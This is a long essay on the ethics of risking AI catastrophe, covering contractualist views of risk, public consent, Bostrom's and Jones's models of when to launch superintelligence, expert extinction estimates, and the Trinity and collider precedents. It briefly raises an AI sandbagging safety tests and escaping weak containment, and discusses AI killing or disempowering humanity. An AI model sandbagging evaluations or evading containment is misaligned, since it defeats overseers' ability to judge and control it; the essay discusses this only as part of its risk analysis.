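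On the *ex post* view, doctors should choose the vaccine that paralyses, because about 1,000 children would die if doctors chose the other one, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On the *ex ante* view, doctors should choose the riskier vaccine, because before anyone knows who will die, each child's complaint against it is only 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death.

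Frick defends this answer by considering one child at a time. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The riskier vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so a doctor who cared only about that child would choose it. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they chose what was best for their child, given what they knew.

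### A vaccine and an experiment with the same risk

Suppose a new vaccine gives each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. It will almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people. Suppose also that a physics experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once. In this example, both bring each person the same modest benefit, and everyone would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to get it.

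| | Vaccine | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Verdict *ex ante* | Permissible | Permissible |
| Verdict *ex post* | Forbidden, because some people will certainly die | Unclear, because probably nobody will have a complaint |

The *ex ante* view treats the vaccine and the experiment alike because each person has the same prospects in both. Many people will feel that this misses something, because the vaccine would leave survivors and a failed experiment would not. A contractualist can account for part of this difference, since a mother has a personal reason to care whether her children would outlive her and so has a stronger complaint against the experiment. But contractualism leaves out impersonal reasons, such as the value of human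 civilisation, and these are a large part of why extinction seems worse.

The problem with the *ex post* view is that it forbids the vaccine, because somebody is practically certain to die and that person's complaint would outweigh anyone else's complaint about missing a modest benefit. The same reasoning would rule out most roads and large building projects. *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), by the legal scholar Barbara Fried, argues that such a principle would rule out all action if it covered ordinary risky conduct.

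The *ex post* view's implications for the experiment are less clear. If only the actual outcome matters, the experiment will very probably prove permissible, but nobody can know this when deciding whether to run it. If complaints count in proportion to the chance that anyone will have them, the experiment is about a million times less objectionable than the vaccine. That seems perverse, since it favours the option that could kill everyone. If every possible complaint counts in full, the view forbids both options, and car journeys as well. The view depends on knowing that somebody will die, so it gives little guidance about a small chance of harming everyone.

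Rüger thinks contractualists should still prefer an amended *ex post* view, because the *ex ante* view makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weak. The villain will either shoot and kill the hostage in the weak box or shoot at the other 25. Flying glass will disfigure those 25, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5.

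If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that she should be spared. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Killing the person in the weak box then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so the *ex ante* view favours the killing. Rüger does not see why making the boxes opaque should make the killing acceptable.

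This is a serious objection to the *ex ante* view of the vaccine, because a genetic test might reveal the 8,000 people who would die. It does not apply to the experiment, which would kill either everyone or nobody, so no test could pick out its victims. The *ex ante* view is therefore easier to defend for extinction than for the cases that philosophers usually discuss. It is harder to defend if an AI disaster would kill only some people, such as those in countries without good defences.

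*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), by the philosopher Aaron James, presents a dilemma in which the *ex post* view makes most public policy hard to justify, while the *ex ante* view may recommend much the same as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. People would then have some complaint about the experiment even if it did no damage, because they had to live with the danger. This would explain why the careless brick-thrower does wrong even when the brick hits nobody.

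On all of these views, a one-in-a-million risk does not look very serious for any one person. But if the chance of extinction is 10%, each person's *ex ante* complaint is a tenth as strong as a complaint against certain death. To answer that complaint, a company would have to offer everyone a very large expected benefit, and a healthy 20-year-old would be the hardest to satisfy.

### Why medical consent does not transfer

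A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent, and a patient who refuses does not prevent the surgeon from treating anyone else. But if one person refuses the risk of extinction from advanced AI, the company must either stop the project for everyone or expose that person anyway. Häggström concludes that the medical rule does not suit engineering projects on this scale, because giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress.

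Consent can also come too late for people to shape the plan. A patient usually accepts or refuses a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. If AI companies asked the public to approve a finished plan in the same way, people would have no chance to ask for a slower project or a safer kind of AI. They need a say in which options are considered, as well as a vote on the final plan.

The closest precedent is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Nobody could opt out of geoengineering either. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers three kinds of consent that might make it legitimate.

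Explicit consent means asking people. Asking everyone would be practically impossible, and informing them properly would be hard when scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects.

Implied consent is agreement inferred from what people have accepted elsewhere. An AI company might point to the millions who pay for its chatbot, or to the risks people accept from cars and power stations. But Wong observes that this inference requires the risks to be comparable, and that the values people apply in a market may not carry over to other decisions. People who pay for a chatbot to help with a letter have not thereby agreed to the creation of superintelligence. The inference also gives a great deal of power to the experts who decide which risks are comparable.

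Hypothetical consent means asking what reasonable people would accept under fair conditions. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would maximise expected value. Rawls's choosers would probably reject a risk of extinction taken for the sake of greater comfort, while Harsanyi's might accept it. It is also unclear why an imagined agreement should bind someone who objects.

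Wong argues that the kind of consent people prefer depends on their view of democracy, and he does not choose one kind himself. Someone who believes in direct participation will want explicit consent, while someone content with representatives may accept decisions by legitimate institutions that act for everyone affected. This second approach is more practical for AI, although no such institution yet decides whether companies may build it.

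### People who cannot be asked

Future generations cannot consent to any decision that affects them, including a decision not to build AI, so the lack of their consent does not show that a project is wrong. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, similarly argues that appeals to the consent of future generations are confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that children would inherit.

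Contractualism does not give future people much protection either. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) argues that efforts to prevent catastrophe typically give people in the far future only extremely weak claims, whether judged *ex ante* or *ex post*. Longtermists would add these claims into an enormous total, but a contractualist who denies that many headaches can outweigh one person's life cannot do so, even for 10¹⁶ people. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, she also argues that the two views conflict.

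A government could still appoint a guardian for future generations, with the power to delay a project and demand reasons for it. The guardian would have to decide whom to represent. People born into a world controlled by AI would have an obvious complaint against whoever built the AI. On the person-affecting view, no future people would have a complaint about extinction, because none would exist. A guardian who held that view would focus more on permanent disempowerment, while one who counted possible people would think extinction at least as bad. The government would therefore be taking a side in this dispute when it chose the guardian.

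### Asking the public

Häggström wants democratic consent rather than a veto for each person. He calls for elections that centre on AI risk, with voters who are well informed about it, and says that we currently have neither. He would want this even without a danger of extinction, because AI companies' plans could transform every part of society. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that the least one could ask for is consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent in a recent paper on when to build superintelligence. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence publicly called for a ban and also made strong public support a condition for lifting it.

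A vote would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but it would not amount to consent. The United States, where most of the leading research takes place, has about 4% of the world's people, so an American election would leave out nearly everyone at risk. Even if two-thirds of the world voted in favour, more than 2.6 billion people would not have agreed. Although a majority can authorise a government to act, it cannot consent for those who voted against. They would still need something like Hansson's rule, which requires the project to benefit them too, and on fair terms.

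An opinion poll is an even weaker form of consent. The people who answer speak only for themselves, often after a few seconds' thought, and no company has to stop if they say no. The wording can also change the result. Someone may favour "AI that cures cancer" and oppose "AI that could kill everyone", although both may describe the same project. A good poll would state the possible benefits and dangers together, offer slower development as an option, and ask what chance of disaster people would accept.

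Such a poll would still help test claims about what people want. Häggström guesses that if an average person were offered the prospect of living to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think the question was crazy, but he gives no survey evidence. If a large, representative sample answered as he expects, companies could hardly claim that the public had implicitly accepted the risk. If many people took the offer, he would have to explain why their preference should not count.

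A healthy majority could vote to wait over the objections of someone with a fatal disease, who might gladly accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure. The right Hansson describes protects people against risks that others impose, and the voters did not impose the disease. But if the government forbids a willing company to develop a treatment, the patient can fairly ask the majority to justify the ban to them as well.

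## The view that delay costs more lives than it saves

A dying patient who would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure differs from other people mainly in having less time to live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that without some great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades. He thinks AI research is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but a successful operation would bring many healthier years. Without surgery, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months.

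About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people it could have saved would die during a delay. For the purposes of the paper, he takes the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

### The 97% result

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching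 raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if

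x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the formula again gives a cut-off of 97%. If life also became twice as good, the cut-off would rise to nearly 99%. The length of the extra life matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Even a 33% risk is far above what most people would call tolerable. But the comparison is with never launching, which few people who want to slow AI research are proposing. Waiting may also make a launch safer, just as a heart patient may be able to wait for a better surgeon.

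### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe each year, but people die in the meantime. If the launch takes place after *t* years, the average person's remaining life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

where p(t) is the risk of catastrophe at that time. The first part is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second part multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is the one that makes the total as large as possible.

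A simplified example, which is not Bostrom's, shows how this works. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 20% a year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. Ignore the value of the years people live while they wait, which is small next to 1,400. Waiting helps by making success more likely, and it harms the people who die before the launch and so lose their chance of benefiting. With *r* for the rate at which the risk falls, waiting is worthwhile as long as

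r × p > m₀ × (1 − p)

The two sides are equal when *p* is m₀ / (r + m₀), which is 2.5 / (20 + 2.5), or about 11%. The risk falls to that level after about three years.

| Years waited | Risk if launched then | Gain from waiting (percentage points a year) | Loss from waiting (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 16.4% | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 13.4% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
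| 3 | 11.0% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, his formula makes it best to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk falls by 5% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90% a year, it drops to less than two years because the work is soon done.

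The 2.5% figure overstates how many people would die during a delay. It follows from the assumption that people with 40 years left to live face the same risk of death every year. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If 0.8% replaces 2.5% in the simplified example, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 4%, after roughly eight years. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's main point still holds, since the best delay is still finite, but the correction more than doubles the wait and cuts the risk at launch by more than half.

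### What moves the date

Bostrom tests several other assumptions. People may care less about benefits the further off they are, which economists represent with a yearly discount rate. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. He also allows for diminishing returns, meaning that ten extra years are worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even for a small bonus, though they should be willing to if every year counted equally.

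His formulas give the following results for the same example, with a 20% risk that falls at 20% a year and his original death rate.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 3.1 years | 11% |
| 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 10% |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 1.3 years | 16% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | About 2.5 years | 12% |
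| 3% discount rate, later life ten times as good | None | 20% |

Discounting on its own favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting favours an earlier date, because an impatient person wants that life to begin soon. Diminishing returns make people more careful with the life they already have.

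People's interests also differ. A sick person with a 10% chance of dying each year should, under the simplified rule, accept any launch risk below 10/(20 + 10), or 33%, and so would want to launch at once. A healthy 20-year-old, with about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, would do best to wait until the launch risk was well under 1%, which would take more than 15 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier date.

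If a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, the priority could go to young people instead. Old people would then gain little from living for centuries, and the main concern would be that a failed launch might deprive young people of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people see little value in great age only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites research on hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

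Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since young people also want their parents to live. This conclusion seems hasty. A grandmother who chooses an early launch of advanced AI risks the 60 years her granddaughter could otherwise expect, while a granddaughter who chooses to wait risks the few years her grandmother has left, along with the chance of many more. Whether these risks balance depends on how much both of them value centuries of extra life, which neither has experienced.

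### Why Bostrom would pause late

In the models so far, safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easiest problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 5% or 10% a year before such a system exists, then at 70% a year for a few weeks or months, at 25% a year for about another year, and much more slowly after that.

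If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, three months of the fastest progress, followed by a year in which the risk falls by 25%, would bring it down to about 11%. After that it would fall by only 5% or 10% a year, and under the simplified rule launching would be better than waiting. This explains Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the system, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up the early work to reach the productive pause sooner.

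In another model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, so they do better than with any fixed launch date. Bostrom notes that such tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also become useless if the system is sandbagging.

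The case for a late pause depends on the burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no data. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model offers some support. But pausing with a finished superintelligence on the company's computers would be safe only if containment were much better than it was in the company's 2026 tests.

Bostrom also fears that an early or badly run pause could do harm. People might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. Better chips might accumulate in the meantime, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. Or a temporary halt might become permanent, because each time a planned launch date arrived, people would prefer to put off the launch a little longer.

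A medical breakthrough from another source would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, because the wait would carry less risk of death than ten years does today. He considers this scenario more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. AI short of superintelligence could also speed up medical research, and the more likely that is, the weaker the comparison with a patient who has only one possible operation.

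### More wealth or longer life

Almost all of the benefit in Bostrom's simplest models comes from longer life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2024, asks how much risk faster economic growth alone would justify. Using advanced AI for a year raises consumption by 10% but carries a small chance of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

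d × v < g

where *d* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, society should go on using AI until *v* reaches 10.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more consumption to them, because extra goods add less and less to their wellbeing. How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing when gamma is 1, while wellbeing approaches an upper limit when gamma is 2 or more.

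| Gamma | Best period of AI use at 1% risk a year | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, stopping immediately is the best choice in all three cases. Each year then brings a loss of 2% × 6, or 12% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off, and nobody can say with confidence which is closer to the truth. A government therefore can't use his results to decide whether to allow AI research, but they show how little risk the promise of wealth may justify. With gamma at 2, even unlimited consumption would raise wellbeing by only one-sixth, which would be worth a one-time extinction risk of at most 1 in 7.

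Poorer people have more to gain. Suppose gamma is 2, the risk is 2% a year, and everyone's wellbeing depends on consumption in the same way. Someone with half the average American's consumption would want to use AI for about five years, at a total risk of 10%, while the average American would want to stop at once.

Jones's case for caution no longer holds if AI also makes people live longer. Extra years of life do not become less valuable as people gain more of them, the way extra possessions do, and they can be weighed directly against the lives that extinction would take. He agrees with Bostrom on this, but a government that expects AI to bring mainly economic growth has no reason to accept risks nearly as high as those Bostrom would accept.

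Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model to cover pauses for safety work. Because of an error, the original code could return a good pause length instead of the best one. Houlden published corrected code in August 2025, and in its results pausing is best under some assumptions. A government would be unwise to base a decision on the exact output of any of these models.

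### What a higher average can hide

Superintelligence might bring a much smaller gain than Bostrom assumes. If it raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best delay in the example with a 20% starting risk would rise from three years to more than eight, and the risk at launch would be below 4%. But someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance of the full 1,400 years, and otherwise no gain, should still expect 176 years on average if the launch does not kill everyone. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, that would justify any risk below 77%.

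The same average could result if only a tenth of the world's people received the treatment. A launch with a 70% chance of killing everyone would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 53, although nine people in ten would face the danger and gain nothing. The heart patient, by contrast, faces the danger and gets the whole benefit. Bostrom's paper sets aside most questions about who would benefit, so his average supports a launch only with some assurance that the treatment will reach nearly everyone.

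Leaving out future generations has an even larger effect. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula makes it best to launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%, and gives people now alive an average of about 774 more years. Waiting 45 years would reduce the risk to 5%, but under the model's assumptions two-thirds of those people would have died by then, and the average would be about 460 years. Humanity's chance of surviving the launch would rise from 68% to 95%. The formula counts that increase only for its benefit to people now alive, but anyone who gives much weight to later generations will prefer the longer wait.

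Bostrom has himself argued that very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the case for treating AI differently from other policy questions to his essay *Astronomical Waste*. In his new paper, Bostrom does not withdraw that earlier argument or provide a way to combine it with the new one.

The models also treat immediate death as the worst result of a failed launch. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of such a failure. But a treatment that lets people live well for 1,400 years could also keep survivors alive in terrible conditions for that long, and including this possibility could greatly lower the acceptable risk.

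### Bostrom and his critics

Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe in his models could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic used this reading to describe a bargain in which 97% of people die for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would find the bargain monstrous. The bargain is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

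Bostrom replied that a launch raises life expectancy in the simplest model if the risk is below 97%, but that this does not make such a risk acceptable. The later models account for diminishing returns and differences between people, which the first leaves out. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the bargain would leave a few people with everything and the rest with nothing. His point about the 97% is correct. His distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it believes may kill everyone is doing more than failing to prevent an accident. The critic's point also applies to the later models, where the risk at launch can still be 32%.

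Häggström objects that Bostrom substitutes wellbeing for what people want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and a calculation of their own healthy years leaves that wish out. A defender could reply that people are confused and would want the longer life if they thought clearly, which Häggström calls a kind of paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he does reject imposing a 95% chance that everyone is killed in order to give people radically longer lives.

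Häggström complains that Bostrom ignores consent. This is the weakest point in the comparison with surgery, since nobody can opt out of a launch. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a surgeon can work out the risks and benefits for a patient who will make the final decision. Bostrom's calculations could also inform a public vote, but they don't authorize any company to act without one.

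Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability. If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows from one moral view, and Häggström thinks he should take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible position. A philosopher can reasonably examine one part at a time, and the paper states clearly that it does not support any particular policy on its own. But its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations are left out.

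## How likely the catastrophe is and how far estimates can be trusted

Bostrom's formulas, Jones's formulas and the expected-value rule all require a probability of catastrophe. Published figures range from almost zero to 99.99%, both because people disagree about AI and because they have been answering different questions.

### Who has estimated what

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round. In December 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal the year before. About one in ten replied. The results, from 1,580 researchers, came out in September 2026.

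Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates over several rounds and read one another's reasons in between. Attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, also answered a survey that February, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers.

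Several people gave figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic but was giving his own view. He thought the risk from today's models was low. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* adds the words "potentially within a decade".

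Yann LeCun, another pioneer and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger is far smaller but gives no number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports his view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". At the other extreme, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI expects extinction within three years unless governments regulate AI or developers slow down together.

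| Who | What counted | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk |
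| Forecasters in an earlier tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues | Extinction caused by AI | This century | About 3% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Potentially within a decade | 10% |
| Williams | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| LeCun | "Doom" | None stated | Far below the risk of nuclear holocaust |

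The averages hide most of the disagreement. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the AI researchers gave estimates of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The safety leaders' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The Delphi figures are the easiest to misread, because the disaster they describe could be thousands of times smaller than extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The experts estimated each kind of risk separately, such as 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. NDTV reported these as a single 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to real frequencies,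 and that a small change in the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

"Disempowerment" can mean very different futures. One safety leader put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. People often leave out "disempowerment" when they repeat the survey result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in disaster, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey cannot support that claim, because some of the 10% may be for outcomes in which everyone lives.

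The safety leaders' question did not mention AI at all, so their 25% may include some risk from nuclear war and pandemics.

Periods matter just as much. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade until 2100, the total would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

This is more than twice the safety leaders' median. But if all the danger fell in the next ten years, the total by 2100 would be 10%. Hubinger's figure is compatible with either total. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* shortened his period in its summary from the next decade to "this decade", which has little more than three years left.

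Estimates also depend on what people expect governments to do. A researcher may give a low figure because she expects governments to pass strict laws in time. Citing her estimate as evidence that strict laws are unnecessary would then be a mistake.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much estimates can depend on who is asked. The median answer from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% from AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already. But selection does not explain the whole gap, because the questions differed slightly and AI progressed rapidly in the more than two years between them.

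The same problem affects the safety leaders. People rarely make a career of preventing a disaster they think is impossible, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. The interviewers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts and interviewed too many members of safety teams.

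Surveying AI researchers in general avoids some of this, but nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, and nobody knows whether they are more or less worried than those who did. In the 2023 round, the survey team found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood her methods and so underrated the results.

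Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers know the newest models best, but the firms that build the models pay them, and people suspect them of bias in both directions. An employee might play down a danger that could stop the work. Cynics think the companies exaggerate the danger to attract regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that people should be suspicious of her for this reason.

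Small changes in wording can shift survey estimates by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2042. When it asked when people could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The questions are not identical, but a gap of 56 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view and worked one out on the spot. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that the way AI Impacts framed its question about extinction promotes belief in that danger.

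The 10% estimate is less well supported than the number of people who give it may suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models answered the AI Impacts question with a median of exactly 10%, and nine in ten gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. These models learned from text that people wrote, including articles about the survey, so their agreement is better evidence of how often people repeat the number than of whether it is right. Hinton and Hubinger have surely seen the survey too, so their estimates may not be independent of it. Ten per cent is also a convenient way to say that something is unlikely but should not be ignored.

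### The calculation before the Trinity test

Earlier scientists who feared that they might destroy everything could at least check the fear by calculation. Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, physicists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and the energy released would heat the surrounding air and might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

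Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy the hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Fusion can spread only if the gain is larger. They found that the loss would be larger even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than they had reason to expect.

They did not calculate a probability, and their reassuring conclusion held only if their physics was right. At the end of their report, in a passage Häggström quotes, they still wanted more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". A long derivation may contain a mistake, and nobody had yet measured how nitrogen behaves under such conditions.

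Later writers often credit Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, with limiting the acceptable risk of catastrophe to about three in a million. This limit inspired a proposed "Compton constant" for AI. The figure comes from a 1959 interview, and accounts differ on what he meant. Even if he did set such a limit, the three physicists' report contains no probability to compare with it.

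### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 2000, physicists began smashing gold nuclei together at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Some people feared that the collisions would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the whole Earth.

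One reason not to worry about a strangelet catastrophe was that it would require several unlikely conditions to hold together. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a list of these conditions by the physicists Glashow and Wilson. Strangelets would have to exist, which is conceivable, and form reasonably stable lumps, which is unlikely. They would have to be negatively charged, although theory strongly favours a positive charge. And the collider would have to be able to make them, which Glashow and Wilson thought exceedingly unlikely.

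The other reason was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon at enormous energies for billions of years without destroying it. Suppose those collisions are equivalent to a billion collider experiments without a disaster. By the rule for tests without a failure, the chance of disaster in one more experiment is below about three in a billion, with 95% confidence.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects that limits like this look much worse when expressed as expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a risk of three in a billion amounts to 24 expected deaths. He argues that, to be consistent with policies that protect people from radiation, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is one expected death in about 125,000 years. He reaches this figure even on very tolerant assumptions and with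 no value placed on future generations. Kent was criticising the standard of proof, and a limit that is too weak does not show that the collider was dangerous.

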